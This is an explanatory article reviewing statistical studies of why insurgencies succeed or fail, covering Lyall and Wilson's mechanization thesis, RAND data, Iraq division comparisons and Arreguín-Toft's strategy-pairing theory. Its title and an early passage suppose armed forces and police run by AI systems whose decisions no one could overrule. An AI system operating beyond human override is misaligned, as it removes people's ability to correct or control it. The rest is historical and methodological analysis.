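# What predicts whether insurgencies succeed or fail: the quantitative evidence, and what it implies for resistance to AI-run systems

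## What is an insurgency, and who usually wins?

An insurgency is a long violent struggle by a non-state group against the ruling authority, fought mainly by guerrilla methods. Researchers call that authority the incumbent, whether it is a home government or a foreign occupier, and its efforts to defeat the insurgents counterinsurgency. Examples of insurgents include the Spanish irregulars who fought Napoleon's army between 1808 and 1814 and, in the twentieth century, the Algerian nationalists, the Afghan mujahideen and Peru's Shining Path. Much of the classic writing on the subject came from people who had fought in one or two such wars and generalized from them. Over the past few decades, political scientists and economists have instead compiled lists of insurgencies, some with hundreds of cases, and used statistics to study which conditions are associated with victory or defeat.

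Nobody has fought a war against armed forces or police run by AI systems whose decisions no one could overrule. Any estimate of how people would fare has to start from the record of insurgencies against human incumbents, which is the closest evidence available.

### Which wars count

The dataset covering the longest period comes from Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), which compiles 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They include a war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the non-state side followed a guerrilla strategy. They define this as small, mobile groups making hit-and-run attacks on the incumbent, avoiding direct battle where they can, and trying to win the allegiance of at least part of the civilian population. Some wars, such as Vietnam, shifted between guerrilla and conventional fighting, and these count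 if the guerrilla phase lasted longer.

Insurgency and civil war overlap but are not the same. A colonial army fighting rebels overseas faces an insurgency, though few people would call it a civil war, and many civil wars involve few or no guerrillas. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) sort civil wars by the weapons and organization of the two sides. Where both sides have heavy arms, they fight a conventional war with front lines and sieges, as in Spain in the 1930s or Bosnia in the 1990s. Where both are weak, poorly armed militias fight each other. In irregular war, their term for insurgency, the state is much stronger and lightly armed rebels avoid meeting it in the open. Only 54 percent of the civil wars of 1944 to 2004 were irregular. The share was 66 percent during the Cold War and 26 percent among wars that began after 1991, so a finding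 about "civil wars" in general may depend heavily on wars that were not insurgencies.

A movement can also seek the same ends, such as independence or the fall of a government, through strikes, boycotts and mass demonstrations. Lyall and Wilson's list excludes these nonviolent campaigns, no matter how many of their members the government kills.

### How researchers score an ending

Lyall and Wilson score each war from the incumbent's side, as a win, a draw or a loss.

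The incumbent wins if it defeats the insurgents militarily and destroys their organization, or if the war ends without any political concession to them. One example is the Philippine government's suppression of the Huk rebellion, a communist-led peasant uprising, between 1946 and 1951. The war is a draw if the incumbent concedes some of the insurgents' demands but not all, as when the Colombian guerrilla group M-19 gave up its arms in exchange for a place in politics as a legal party. The incumbent loses, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan, if it concedes all or nearly all of the demands, for example by granting independence or giving up power.

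Battlefield results don't count toward the score. An army can win almost every engagement and still lose the war, because the insurgents outlast it or because the fighting erodes its political support at home. France's war in Algeria is the usual example. The nationalist FLN was always much weaker than the French army, but Algeria became independent in 1962.

Scoring an outcome still requires judgment, especially when the fighting dwindles without a formal end. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group whose lists many of the later studies use, has separate codes for a peace agreement, a ceasefire, a government victory and a rebel victory. It uses another code, "low activity", when deaths fall below the threshold for inclusion without any formal end to the war. Under Lyall and Wilson's rules, a war that ended this way with no concessions would count as a win for the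 incumbent.

### The record since 1800

Incumbents used to win about four insurgencies in five. Since the First World War they have won well under half.

| Incumbent | Wins before the First World War | Wins after it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

The great powers here are the states that historians of war usually classify that way, such as Britain, France and Russia throughout the period, the United States from 1898 and China from 1950. That status made little difference in Lyall and Wilson's figures. Great powers and other incumbents won at almost the same rate before the war, and both groups' win rates then fell by 40 percentage points or more. Incumbents did best between 1850 and 1875. Lyall and Wilson attribute most of the decline to armies replacing foot soldiers with vehicles, but there are several competing explanations.

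If governments win 40 percent of insurgencies, the other 60 percent includes draws as well as insurgent victories. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization that works largely for the US government, counted these separately in *How Insurgencies End*, a 2010 study by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki. Of the 89 insurgencies in the study, nearly all from after 1945, governments had won 28 and insurgents 26. Another 19 had ended in some kind of compromise, and 16 were still going on or had no clear result. Leaving out those 16, governments won 38 percent and insurgents 36 percent. The government share is close to Lyall and Wilson's figures for the same era, though the two teams chose their cases separately and distinguished victory from compromise differently. Among modern insurgencies large enough to be included in these studies, then, the two sides have been about equally likely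 to win outright.

A list of insurgencies that killed at least 1,000 people makes insurgents look more successful than they are, because it leaves out every rising that the police broke up in its first month. This is a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the cases studied differ from the rest to begin with. RAND states that most insurgencies fail, and cites an estimate that every Latin American rising on the Cuban model failed, many so completely that not even their names survive. RAND's 89 cases show near parity because the list excludes failures of that sort.

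Selection also affects the comparison between centuries. Lyall and Wilson found 105 cases from before 1900 and call this "surely an undercount", because some incumbents destroyed the insurgents and their whole society, leaving little evidence for historians. Nearly all the missing wars would be incumbent victories, so incumbents' true win rate before 1900 was probably above 80 percent, and the later fall was probably steeper than the table shows.

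A harder problem is that the two halves of the table may describe different kinds of war. Kalyvas and Balcells point out that many irregular wars before 1944 were wars of colonial conquest, in which a modern army fought people with far simpler weapons. Conquering a society for the first time may be a different task from holding a province whose people have newspapers, political parties and a neighboring country willing to arm them. Lyall and Wilson answer that the cases are comparable because guerrilla warfare is very old and doesn't depend on any particular technology, and they test their explanations within each era as well as across both. This is a reasonable defense of the statistics, but part of the fall in win rates may still reflect a change in what incumbents were trying to do.

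### Starting a war, prolonging it and winning it

Whether an insurgency begins, how long it lasts and who wins are separate questions, which researchers call onset, duration and outcome. A finding about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Even if insurgencies break out mostly in poor, mountainous countries, it doesn't follow that poverty and mountains help insurgents win.

Rough terrain predicts where civil wars start, but the evidence doesn't show that it helps insurgents win. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, found that civil war is more likely in countries with poverty, political instability, rough terrain and a large population. Lyall and Wilson found that the height of the terrain made no detectable difference to who won once an insurgency was under way. Mountains may lead to more wars by letting a few dozen armed people survive their first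 year, when police on a plain would have caught them. But surviving in the mountains doesn't help them bring down a government in the capital. A selection effect may also hide any real advantage the terrain gives. If mountains protect weak movements that would have failed elsewhere, the mountainous wars in the data will include more weak movements.

Similarly, a condition that prolongs an insurgency does not necessarily help it win. The median insurgency in RAND's set lasted ten years, and governments did slightly better in the longer ones, although the relationship was weak. In preliminary work, Kalyvas and Balcells found that irregular wars last longer than other civil wars and that governments are more likely to win them.

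### The main data sets

Most of the quantitative studies draw on a few collections, which set different thresholds for what counts as a war.

- The Correlates of War project, which began at the University of Michigan in the 1960s, lists wars since 1816 and publishes a widely used index of each state's military and economic power.
- The Uppsala Conflict Data Program has a much lower bar. As Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, explains, 25 battle deaths in a calendar year make an armed conflict and 1,000 make a war. The list covers 1946 to 2025 and pairs the government with each rebel group that it fights.
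- Fearon and Laitin's list has about 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, each with at least 1,000 dead. The Basque conflict in Spain and France is missing because it had killed 836, according to an account of the research from Stanford University, where both men teach.
- The Non-State Actor data, by David Cunningham, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Idean Salehyan, describe the rebel groups in the Uppsala lists, including their strength relative to the government and their foreign support.
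- The RAND case collections are smaller and more detailed. For the 89 cases, RAND began with Fearon and Laitin's list, dropped some wars and added others, and had its analysts answer a long questionnaire about each.

These sources are not independent, so agreement between two studies that both start from Fearon and Laitin's list is weaker confirmation than it looks. Lyall and Wilson also drew on the first three, but 135 of their 286 cases appear in none of the earlier data sets they consulted. Many of the older cases came from military encyclopedias.

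### How to read a regression result

Nearly all of these studies report regressions, which estimate how an outcome changes with one condition while holding other measured conditions fixed.

Suppose someone has data on 200 insurgencies and wants to know whether a rebel radio station hurts the incumbent. The incumbent won 25 of the 100 wars in which the rebels had a station and 50 of the 100 in which they didn't.

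Regressions of this type use odds, which are the number of wins divided by the number of failures to win. The incumbent's odds are 50 to 50, or 1, without a radio station and 25 to 75, or one third, with one. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the odds ratio, 0.33. Published tables usually show the natural logarithm of this ratio, called the coefficient, which here is −1.10. A negative coefficient means the condition goes with fewer incumbent wins, a positive coefficient means it goes with more, and zero means there is no association.

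With only two hundred wars, chance alone could produce some gap between the groups. The 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the odds ratio in this example, it runs from 0.18 to 0.61. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the whole interval lies below 1, so researchers would call the result statistically significant. With only 20 wars in each group and the same win rates, the interval would run from 0.09 to 1.27. The data would then be consistent with the radio station having a very large effect or none. Results called "not significant" are often this uncertain, so they are a poor reason to conclude that a condition has no effect.

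Now suppose that foreign patrons tend to supply the radio stations, along with weapons and money. Splitting the same 200 wars by whether the rebels had a patron gives these incumbent wins:

| | Rebels with a station | Rebels without one |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign patron | 18 of 90 | 8 of 40 |
| No patron | 7 of 10 | 42 of 60 |
| All wars | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The incumbent wins 20 percent of the time when the rebels have a patron and 70 percent when they don't, whether or not there is a radio station. A regression that includes both conditions would give the station a coefficient of zero and the patron a large negative one. In such studies, "other things equal" covers only the factors that researchers thought of and managed to measure, so a researcher with no data on patrons would still conclude that the station affected the outcome.

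In Lyall and Wilson's full model, which covers 285 of the 286 wars, the coefficient for an incumbent that is a foreign occupier is −0.92. Among wars similar in era, foreign support for the rebels, national power and several other respects, this multiplies the odds of a better outcome for the incumbent by about 0.40, with an interval from roughly 0.20 to 0.81. The finding that occupiers do worse is fairly secure, but the difference could be anywhere from modest to drastic.

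Lyall and Wilson also convert their coefficients into percentage changes, which are easy to misread. For the period after 1918, they estimate that being an occupier cuts the incumbent's chance of victory by 59 percent. This is a relative change, so an incumbent with a 40 percent chance of winning would drop to about 16 percent. A few of their intervals extend past minus 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability and presumably results from how they simulated the range. Those intervals are best read as signs of a large but imprecisely estimated effect.

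## Do mechanized armies do worse against insurgents?

Lyall and Wilson attribute most of the fall in incumbents' win rates since the First World War to mechanization, which they measure by how many armored vehicles an army has relative to its soldiers. They argue that as armies replaced foot soldiers with vehicles, they got better at fighting other armies and worse at finding out who the insurgents were. In their data, more mechanized armies lost more often, but it is much less certain that mechanization was the cause, and several later studies of the war in Iraq suggest otherwise.

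### How vehicles could cost an army information

Until the First World War, armies got most of their food, water and fodder by buying, requisitioning or looting it from people who lived near the fighting. Lyall and Wilson call these foraging armies. They were often brutal, but their soldiers had to deal with villagers constantly. This taught them the local language and who was feuding with whom, and helped them find people willing to inform or to serve in locally recruited forces. Most of the soldiers were infantry, so a foraging army could also keep many of them in a contested district.

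This contact was useful because insurgents hide among civilians. An incumbent has to work out who is who before it can punish or reward the right people. Political scientists call this the identification problem. An army that knows a district well can be selective, which means that it targets particular people, regardless of how much violence it uses against them.

From the 1870s, railways made armies less dependent on villagers for supplies, since an army could now stock depots by train. Tanks, trucks and aircraft ended that dependence, a change Lyall and Wilson date to the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917. A mechanized army depends on long supply lines from home because no village can provide its fuel and spare parts. Its vehicles also leave fewer soldiers for other work. An American M1A2 tank needs a crew of four, plus other soldiers to maintain and supply it, and when a patrol gets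 out of its vehicles, some soldiers must stay behind to guard them. To keep supply manageable, the army lives on a few large, isolated bases.

Soldiers in a mechanized army pass through many villages without getting to know most of them. They can't protect an informer once they have driven away, so people have less reason to inform. Lyall and Wilson call the result information starvation. An army that lacks information arrests or kills many of the wrong people, and once the innocent are as likely to suffer as the guilty, joining the insurgents may seem safer. The army is also slow to find out that its approach is failing, and the insurgents may have established themselves by then.

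Lyall and Wilson give an example from Vietnam, where marines on foot protected some hamlets and the army's mechanized units protected similar ones. Evaluators routinely judged the marines' hamlets more politically reliable, because the marines were always there.

Lyall and Wilson think armies kept buying vehicles because governments came to see a mechanized army as something a modern state should have, and because the United States and the Soviet Union rebuilt their Cold War clients' armies to resemble their own. Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen ended up at least as mechanized as Britain or Russia. Across the wars in the data, mechanization has almost no correlation with democracy (−0.03) or national power (0.02), so a link between mechanization and defeat can't simply reflect rich democracies losing more often.

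### The test across 167 wars

Lyall and Wilson measured mechanization in 167 wars between 1918 and 2005 by dividing the number of soldiers in the incumbent's whole national army by its number of tanks, armored personnel carriers and similar vehicles. They used figures from the year before each war, so that the course of the war could not affect the ratio. They then sorted the armies into four groups of about equal size. Armies in the least mechanized group had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and those in the most mechanized group had between 11 and 108.

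With the other conditions held fixed, the coefficient for mechanization is −0.30 per step. Each step up the scale therefore multiplies the incumbent's odds of winning by about 0.74 (*e* to the power of −0.30), a reduction of about a quarter. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top takes three steps, which multiplies the odds by about 0.41 (0.74³). This would lower a 50 percent chance of winning, or odds of 1 to 1, to odds of 0.41 to 1, or a 29 percent chance.

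The same calculation works for the other conditions that mattered in these models. External support is scored 0 if the insurgents had none, 1 if they had either material aid or sanctuary in a neighboring country, and 2 if they had both. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors.

| Change in condition | Odds of winning multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes | Plausible range |
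|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanization, lowest to highest step | 0.41 | 29% | 15–48% |
| External support for insurgents, none to both kinds | 0.20 | 17% | 9–29% |
| Incumbent is a foreign occupier | 0.27 | 21% | 11–36% |
| Incumbent uses more than 25 helicopters (1945–2005) | 0.27 | 21% | 10–39% |

Although the study's title refers to mechanization, mechanization has the smallest estimated effect of the four predictors and the widest range, which nearly includes no effect. External support and foreign occupation look like stronger predictors.

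The helicopter result is the most striking in raw numbers. Incumbents that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, or 12.5 percent, while the rest won 41 of 103, or about 40 percent. Lyall and Wilson take helicopters as further evidence of a mechanized way of fighting. But they counted the helicopters an incumbent sent to the war itself, so this measure lacks the safeguard of using prewar figures. A government facing a dangerous insurgency has good reason to send helicopters, and it would be more likely to lose even without them. We can't tell from these figures whether that explains the losses or whether the helicopters did harm.

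A result unrelated to vehicles also gives the information argument some support. After 1945, incumbents did worse in conflict areas with more languages. The estimate is uncertain, but we would expect this pattern if outsiders struggle to gather information in such places.

### What the published percentages measure

Lyall and Wilson report their main result as a −50 percent change in the "expected probability" of victory between the lowest and highest steps, with an interval from −89 to −7 percent. This sounds like a proportional fall, and it could be one, since the coefficient implies that the incumbent's chance would halve if it started at about 31 percent.

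Other figures in the study don't fit that reading, whatever the starting chance of winning. The published figure for the change from the foraging era to the mechanized era is −89 percent, with an interval from −155 to −33, one of those that run past −100. The coefficient is −1.77, which multiplies the odds of winning by 0.17, a cut of 83 percent. The probability of winning always falls by a smaller percentage than the odds, so a fall of 89 percent is too large. The figure of −87 percent for external support is also too large, since its coefficient allows a fall of at most about 80 percent.

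The numbers can't be percentage points either, since those also stop at 100. Lyall and Wilson used a program called Clarify, which simulates the predicted result under two conditions and subtracts one from the other. The coefficients are too small for the published figures to be differences in average outcome scores, which run from 0 for a loss to 2 for a win and so could change by more than 100 percent. It isn't clear what the percentages measure, so the coefficients are a safer guide to the size of the effects.

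### How well the association holds up

Lyall and Wilson tested the result in several ways. The most useful was to add a separate term for each decade, which in effect compares armies that fought in the same ten years. Armies that were more mechanized still did worse, which makes it less likely that mechanization was only standing in for something else that grew over the century, such as nationalism or global news media. The result also held when they allowed for differences between world regions, dropped the German and Japanese cases from the Second World War, and counted only outright wins or only outright losses.

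Their check on national differences is less convincing. They added one term for countries that had done unusually well overall and another for countries that had done unusually badly. A strict check would have compared each country with itself at different levels of mechanization.

A second weakness is that the scale describes the whole national army, which may have been quite different from the force that fought the insurgents. A government that keeps thousands of tanks on a hostile border but sends light infantry against the insurgents would still score as highly mechanized. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller than it is, but they could exaggerate it if countries with many tanks share some other trait that hurts them in guerrilla wars.

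Even if the estimate is right, mechanization is a poor predictor of who wins a given war. Lyall and Wilson report a fit of 0.02 for mechanization alone and 0.11 with the other conditions added, on a measure where 0 means no explanatory power.

### Two American divisions in Iraq

None of this shows that information explains the link between vehicles and defeat. To look for evidence that it does, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighboring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division, despite its name, was the most mechanized unit in the US Army, with 1,690 tanks and other armored vehicles for 17,000 soldiers. The 101st Airborne had 20,000 soldiers and 296 vehicles, most of them unarmored Humvees.

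| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed during the tour | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th covers the 35,000 soldiers of the larger task force it belonged to, so the gap in patrols per soldier was wider than it looks. About 40 to 90 of the 101st's daily patrols included Iraqi forces, who knew the language. The division also set up a telephone line for tips and a program for working with tribal leaders. Tips rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 a week in September and 370 a week by January 2004. The 101st suffered about five attacks a day, and the number fell over time. The 4th had the highest known attack rate of any American division in Iraq, and attacks on it increased sharply after the summer of 2003.

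The army's Inspector General concluded that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers couldn't tell who was of value. Some soldiers also took relatives of suspected insurgents hostage. Lyall and Wilson's theory predicts a similar sequence, in which poor information leads to indiscriminate punishment, which leads to more attacks.

The town of Sharqat comes close to a controlled comparison, because the boundary between the divisions followed the river that runs through it. Soldiers of the 101st regularly patrolled the eastern side on foot, while the 4th made occasional short visits to the western side in vehicles. As lawlessness and insurgent activity grew in the west, the mayor asked the Americans to put the whole town under the 101st. The occupation authority refused because it didn't want to set a precedent.

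The divisions were less well matched in other respects. The 4th was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where many of his generals lived. David Petraeus commanded the 101st and reorganized it around gathering information. Either difference might explain much of the gap in their results. The internal records also came from the 101st and not the 4th, and the interviews covered only 25 soldiers and marines. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

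A footnote complicates the comparison by reporting that the 101st, the "light" division, had 161 helicopters, while the 4th had 96. When Lyall and Wilson classify whole wars, they treat more than 25 helicopters as the mark of a mechanized way of fighting. By that test, both divisions are mechanized, and the 101st is the more mechanized.

The vehicle counts are also hard to reconcile with the four-step national scale. Lyall and Wilson treat the gap between the divisions as a move from the first step to the second, but on their published thresholds, 68 soldiers per vehicle is on the top step and 10 is beyond it. However, they counted the 101st's Humvees, and the scale leaves out unarmored vehicles, so the 101st may belong much lower. The divisions clearly differed in how much time their soldiers spent on foot, but much less clearly in mechanization as the study of 167 wars defines it.

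If time among civilians is what matters, an army has to accept more casualties to get information. The 101st lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th. Lyall and Wilson also assert, without testing it, that there were "no technological shortcuts" to this kind of local knowledge in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. An incumbent that could learn the same things from cameras or phone records might avoid information starvation without sending anyone out on foot.

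### Vehicles, or how soldiers use them?

Critics have focused on how soldiers use their vehicles, which military writers call force employment. The 4th Infantry's soldiers could have walked more, as other mechanized units in Iraq did.

Moyer's (2011) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Death before dismount?*, starts with the 2007 American campaign in Iraq, when a heavily mechanized army suppressed an insurgency it had been failing to suppress, without changing its overall level of mechanization. Moyer argues that the army succeeded because it switched from hunting the enemy to protecting the population. In a regression across Iraqi provinces, he found little evidence that mechanization worsened results. He also compared the heavily mechanized 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment in Tall Afar with the light infantry of the 82nd Airborne in Fallujah, and concluded that how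 a unit used its forces predicted its performance better than its level of mechanization.

Ryan Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, reached a similar view in two papers with the political scientist Jacob Walden. According to Van Wie's summary of the second paper in *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, armor is most useful early on, when insurgents are strong and hold ground. They think that once the incumbent has control, it needs tips from civilians more than protection, so its soldiers should leave their vehicles and operate on foot.

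Their main case is an American armored brigade that arrived in the city of Ramadi in 2006. Insurgents held most of the city and were making close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to drive them out, then set up 12 outposts across the city and increased its patrols on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months. The brigade's tactics don't fully explain the decline, since Sunni tribes in the area were turning against al-Qaeda in Iraq during the same period. But Ramadi shows that a heavily mechanized unit can build contacts among civilians when its commanders decide to.

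The Iraqi evidence doesn't settle whether mechanized armies do worse against insurgents, because the units in these studies came from the American and British armies, which are both highly mechanized. Lyall and Wilson compare armies like these with armies that have far fewer vehicles. Vehicles might make no difference from one Iraqi province to the next and still help to explain why some national armies do worse than others. Lyall and Wilson also accept that a mechanized army can win, but they think it would have to change drastically.

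### Do mechanized armies harm more civilians?

Studies of civilian deaths test a different part of the argument, which is that mechanized armies should kill more civilians if they know less about whom to target.

In their first paper, Van Wie and Walden found the opposite in Iraq. They tracked the mechanization of American and British units by district and month from 2004 to 2008. Mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, which probably spared hundreds of people. They argue that a crew behind armor can wait before firing because it has stabilized guns, a commander who checks the target and some protection, whereas soldiers caught in the open shoot back at once and may call in artillery or aircraft.

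Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, studied the same question in armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016. He followed each pair of government and rebel group from year to year to see whether deliberate killings of civilians changed as the army became more mechanized. This design is stricter than Lyall and Wilson's because it controls for anything constant about a pair, such as terrain or military culture. But it has less variation to analyze, since armies add vehicles slowly.

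Government forces with nearly five armored vehicles per hundred soldiers killed an estimated 80 fewer civilians a year than those with none, but the interval around that estimate is wide enough to include a large fall, a large rise or no change. The result for rebels was clearer. They killed more civilians when they faced a more mechanized army, about 190 more a year in one model and 590 more in another.

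Mehrl explains the pattern with two opposing effects. Mechanization reduces the information an army gets but makes it stronger in battle, and civilians tend to side with whoever looks likely to win. For the government, these effects may roughly cancel out. The rebels face a stronger enemy and lose voluntary support, so they turn to coercion. But the government estimate is imprecise, so an equally good reading is that nobody yet knows whether mechanized armies kill more civilians or fewer.

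None of this directly contradicts Lyall and Wilson. The 4th Infantry alienated Iraqis largely through mass arrests and by forcing its way through traffic, and death counts don't capture either. Still, Lyall and Wilson expected indiscriminate punishment to drive recruitment, and its most serious form, indiscriminate killing, doesn't show up in either study.

Mehrl also lists Smith and Toronto's 2010 article *It's All the Rage* as rejecting Lyall and Wilson's claim outright. Van Wie regards recent work by Fausto Scarinzi as consistent with his own findings. By contrast, Caverley and Sechser's *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (2017) comes closest to supporting Lyall and Wilson. Mehrl cites it for the view that mechanized armies fight longer and less successful campaigns because they have less contact with civilians. Evidence on the length of wars is weaker support than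 it seems, because an army can still win a longer war.

### Can mechanization explain the long decline?

Even if Lyall and Wilson's coefficient is exactly right, mechanization can explain only part of the fall in win rates. Incumbents won about 80 percent of the time before the First World War and roughly 36 percent of the time since. If an incumbent in the middle of the mechanization scale has a 36 percent chance of winning, moving it to the lowest step raises that chance to only about 47 percent, even though an army on that step is close to an infantry army, with at least 834 soldiers for every armored vehicle.

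Lyall and Wilson's scale doesn't measure how armies get their supplies, so it can't show whether even a poorly equipped modern army is supplied by truck and no longer forages, as they could argue. The only variable that captures the whole drop is a marker for wars after 1917, and they concede that many things changed around then. Their evidence on railways tests the foraging argument more directly. Incumbents used railways in 22 of the 119 wars of the foraging era and did somewhat worse in them, though chance could explain the difference.

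Other researchers have looked for causes other than mechanization. Ivan Arreguín-Toft attributes the decline to a mismatch between the two sides' strategies. Paul MacDonald, in a 2013 article, emphasized colonial collaborators, the local people who helped empires rule. Lyall and Wilson also discuss locally recruited forces, but as something an army gains through daily contact with civilians. If some groups in a colonized society already had reasons to side with the empire, however, they could have supplied the local knowledge regardless of how its army got its food.

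Lyall and Wilson's theory predicts that a mechanized army will struggle even with many local allies, because its soldiers rarely meet local people. The collaborator theory implies that such an army could do well. Ramadi fits the collaborator theory better, though it is only one city.

### Do troop numbers matter?

Part of Lyall and Wilson's argument is that vehicles leave an army with too few people on the ground. If so, an incumbent could make up for mechanization by sending more soldiers. Planners often measure troop levels by troop density, the number of soldiers per thousand inhabitants.

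In Iraq, the 101st had about 3 soldiers for every thousand people in its area and the 4th had 5, yet the 101st got more information and suffered fewer attacks, presumably because more of its soldiers were out on patrol. Troop density misses this difference because it counts everyone in uniform, including mechanics, tank crews and clerks who may never speak to a civilian.

Researchers, including Jeffrey Friedman in a 2011 study, have also compared troop numbers across many campaigns. The Dupuy Institute, an American organization that studies war quantitatively, judges this work useful but not definitive. The US government last funded a study of the question in 2010, and the Defense Department later began removing detailed guidance on troop requirements from its counterinsurgency doctrine.

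More data of this kind may not help much, because the selection effect that makes the helicopter figures hard to interpret applies here too. Governments send the most soldiers to the wars that are going worst. Even if every extra battalion improved a government's chances, governments could still be most likely to lose the wars where they had the most troops.

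## Does the match of strategies decide who wins?

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) attributes the decline to how the two sides' strategies pair up, not to how many vehicles or soldiers an army has. He argues that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, so the result of a war between unequal sides depends on the pairing. His data do show a link between the pairing and the outcome, but the link is based on only 22 wars and accounts for little of the decline.

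### Direct and indirect approaches

In this theory, a direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an indirect approach tries to destroy its will to fight.

Arreguín-Toft assumes that the stronger side is the attacker. It can attack directly, by fighting the other army, or indirectly, through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by harming civilians. The weaker side can defend directly, by meeting the attacking army with its own, or indirectly, by fighting as guerrillas. The percentages show how often the stronger side won.

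| | Weaker side defends directly | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks armed forces** | Same approach: 76% | Opposite approaches: 37% |
| **Stronger side uses barbarism** | Opposite approaches: 37% | Same approach: 76% |

Each figure appears twice because Arreguín-Toft published one combined rate for the two same-approach pairings and another for the two opposite-approach pairings. In a review of the later book version, the political scientist Mark Souva (2007) pointed out that readers therefore can't tell how often guerrilla warfare failed or whether barbarism works.

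The American war in Vietnam included all four pairings. The bombing of North Vietnam was an indirect attack on a country that defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft and missiles, and it failed. American units won their pitched battles against North Vietnamese regulars. They did badly when they used artillery and air strikes against guerrillas, because the strikes killed many villagers and turned others against the Americans. The fourth pairing was the forced resettlement of villagers and the Phoenix program, which killed Viet Cong leaders. Arreguín-Toft classifies both as mild barbarism and scores this phase as an American win, though he considers the resettlement a disaster. Phoenix relied on good intelligence about particular people, so its success fits Lyall and Wilson's argument about information at least as well as it fits Arreguín-Toft's argument about strategy.

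He thinks barbarism can defeat guerrillas by destroying the civilian support they depend on, but he doesn't recommend it, because he thinks it always backfires on an attacker who wants lasting political control. French forces used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, and publicity about the torture helped turn people in both France and Algeria against the war.

### Why a mismatch should favor the weaker side

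When both sides fight directly, the stronger side can make full use of its advantage in numbers, so the war should end quickly. Guerrillas avoid that advantage by refusing battle. This gains them time but leaves their farms, towns and families unprotected. To fight this way, they need a sanctuary and a population willing to feed them, give them information and provide new recruits.

Delay hurts the stronger side because its leaders and public expected an easy win. As the war drags on, the leaders must either escalate, which increases the war's toll, or look incompetent, and pressure to withdraw grows. Arreguín-Toft takes this part of the argument from Andrew Mack, who wrote in 1975 that great powers lose small wars because they have less at stake than their opponents. Mack's theory doesn't explain why some of these wars end in weeks and others last for years. Arreguín-Toft argues that this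 political pressure has time to build only when the strategies are mismatched.

The average lengths fit this account. Same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years and opposite-approach wars 4.9 years.

### What the 197 wars show

Arreguín-Toft's data cover 197 wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other. He measures power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure, since great powers have commitments elsewhere, and then requires a ratio of at least 5 to 1.

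His appendix lists only 22 wars with opposite approaches. The weaker side came out ahead in 14 of them, or 63 percent, compared with 24 percent of the roughly 150 same-approach wars. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the 63 percent figure runs from about 43 to 80 percent. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from moderate to very large. Souva reports almost identical rates from the book, which extends the data to 2003. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but the book's data mostly cover the same wars.

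The change over time is harder for the theory to explain. The stronger side's win rates for each half century come from Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, and the shares of opposite-approach wars come from the article.

| Period | Stronger side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
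| 1950–late 1990s | 49% | 22% |

Arreguín-Toft says mismatches became more common because the great powers built armies for fast armored warfare against each other, while rebels from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China. As he expects, stronger sides won less often as mismatches became more common, but the increase in mismatches is too small to explain most of the decline. If stronger sides win 76 percent of same-approach wars and 37 percent of mismatched ones, raising the share of mismatches from 6 to 22 percent lowers their overall win rate by about 6 percentage points, whereas the actual fall was 39 points.

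Most of the decline must therefore have happened among wars with the same pairing of strategies, and the figures in the appendix support this. Stronger sides won more than nine in ten of the same-approach wars that began before 1850 but only about six in ten of those that began after 1950, so something other than the match of strategies was making them lose more often.

### Problems with the cases and the coding

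A country can meet the 10 to 1 threshold with just over three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent, because the measure multiplies the two. The measure also ignores the quality of an army, so the list includes the Six-Day War of 1967 as a win for the weaker side, Israel. Arreguín-Toft concedes that the measure is imperfect, but he wanted one he could calculate for two centuries, and national income figures don't go back before the 1920s. He set the ratio high to make the stronger side's defeats more puzzling.

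The list also mixes insurgencies with colonial conquests and wars between states, such as the Gulf War of 1991. Arreguín-Toft expects the same logic to hold when a government fights rebels. He accepts that colonial wars may be a special case, but replies that if power decides wars, the stronger side should still have won them. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks only power matters, but it doesn't show that a result drawn from all these wars holds for insurgencies.

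More seriously, he classified the strategies knowing how the wars had gone. In the 29 wars where strategies changed, he classified the whole war by the last pairing. The British began the South African War of 1899 to 1902 by attacking the Boer armies, and later put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. The war counts as a same-approach victory because it ended that way. An army that keeps trying strategies until one works will always finish on a winning one, so this rule could link the final pairing to victory even if the pairing had no effect.

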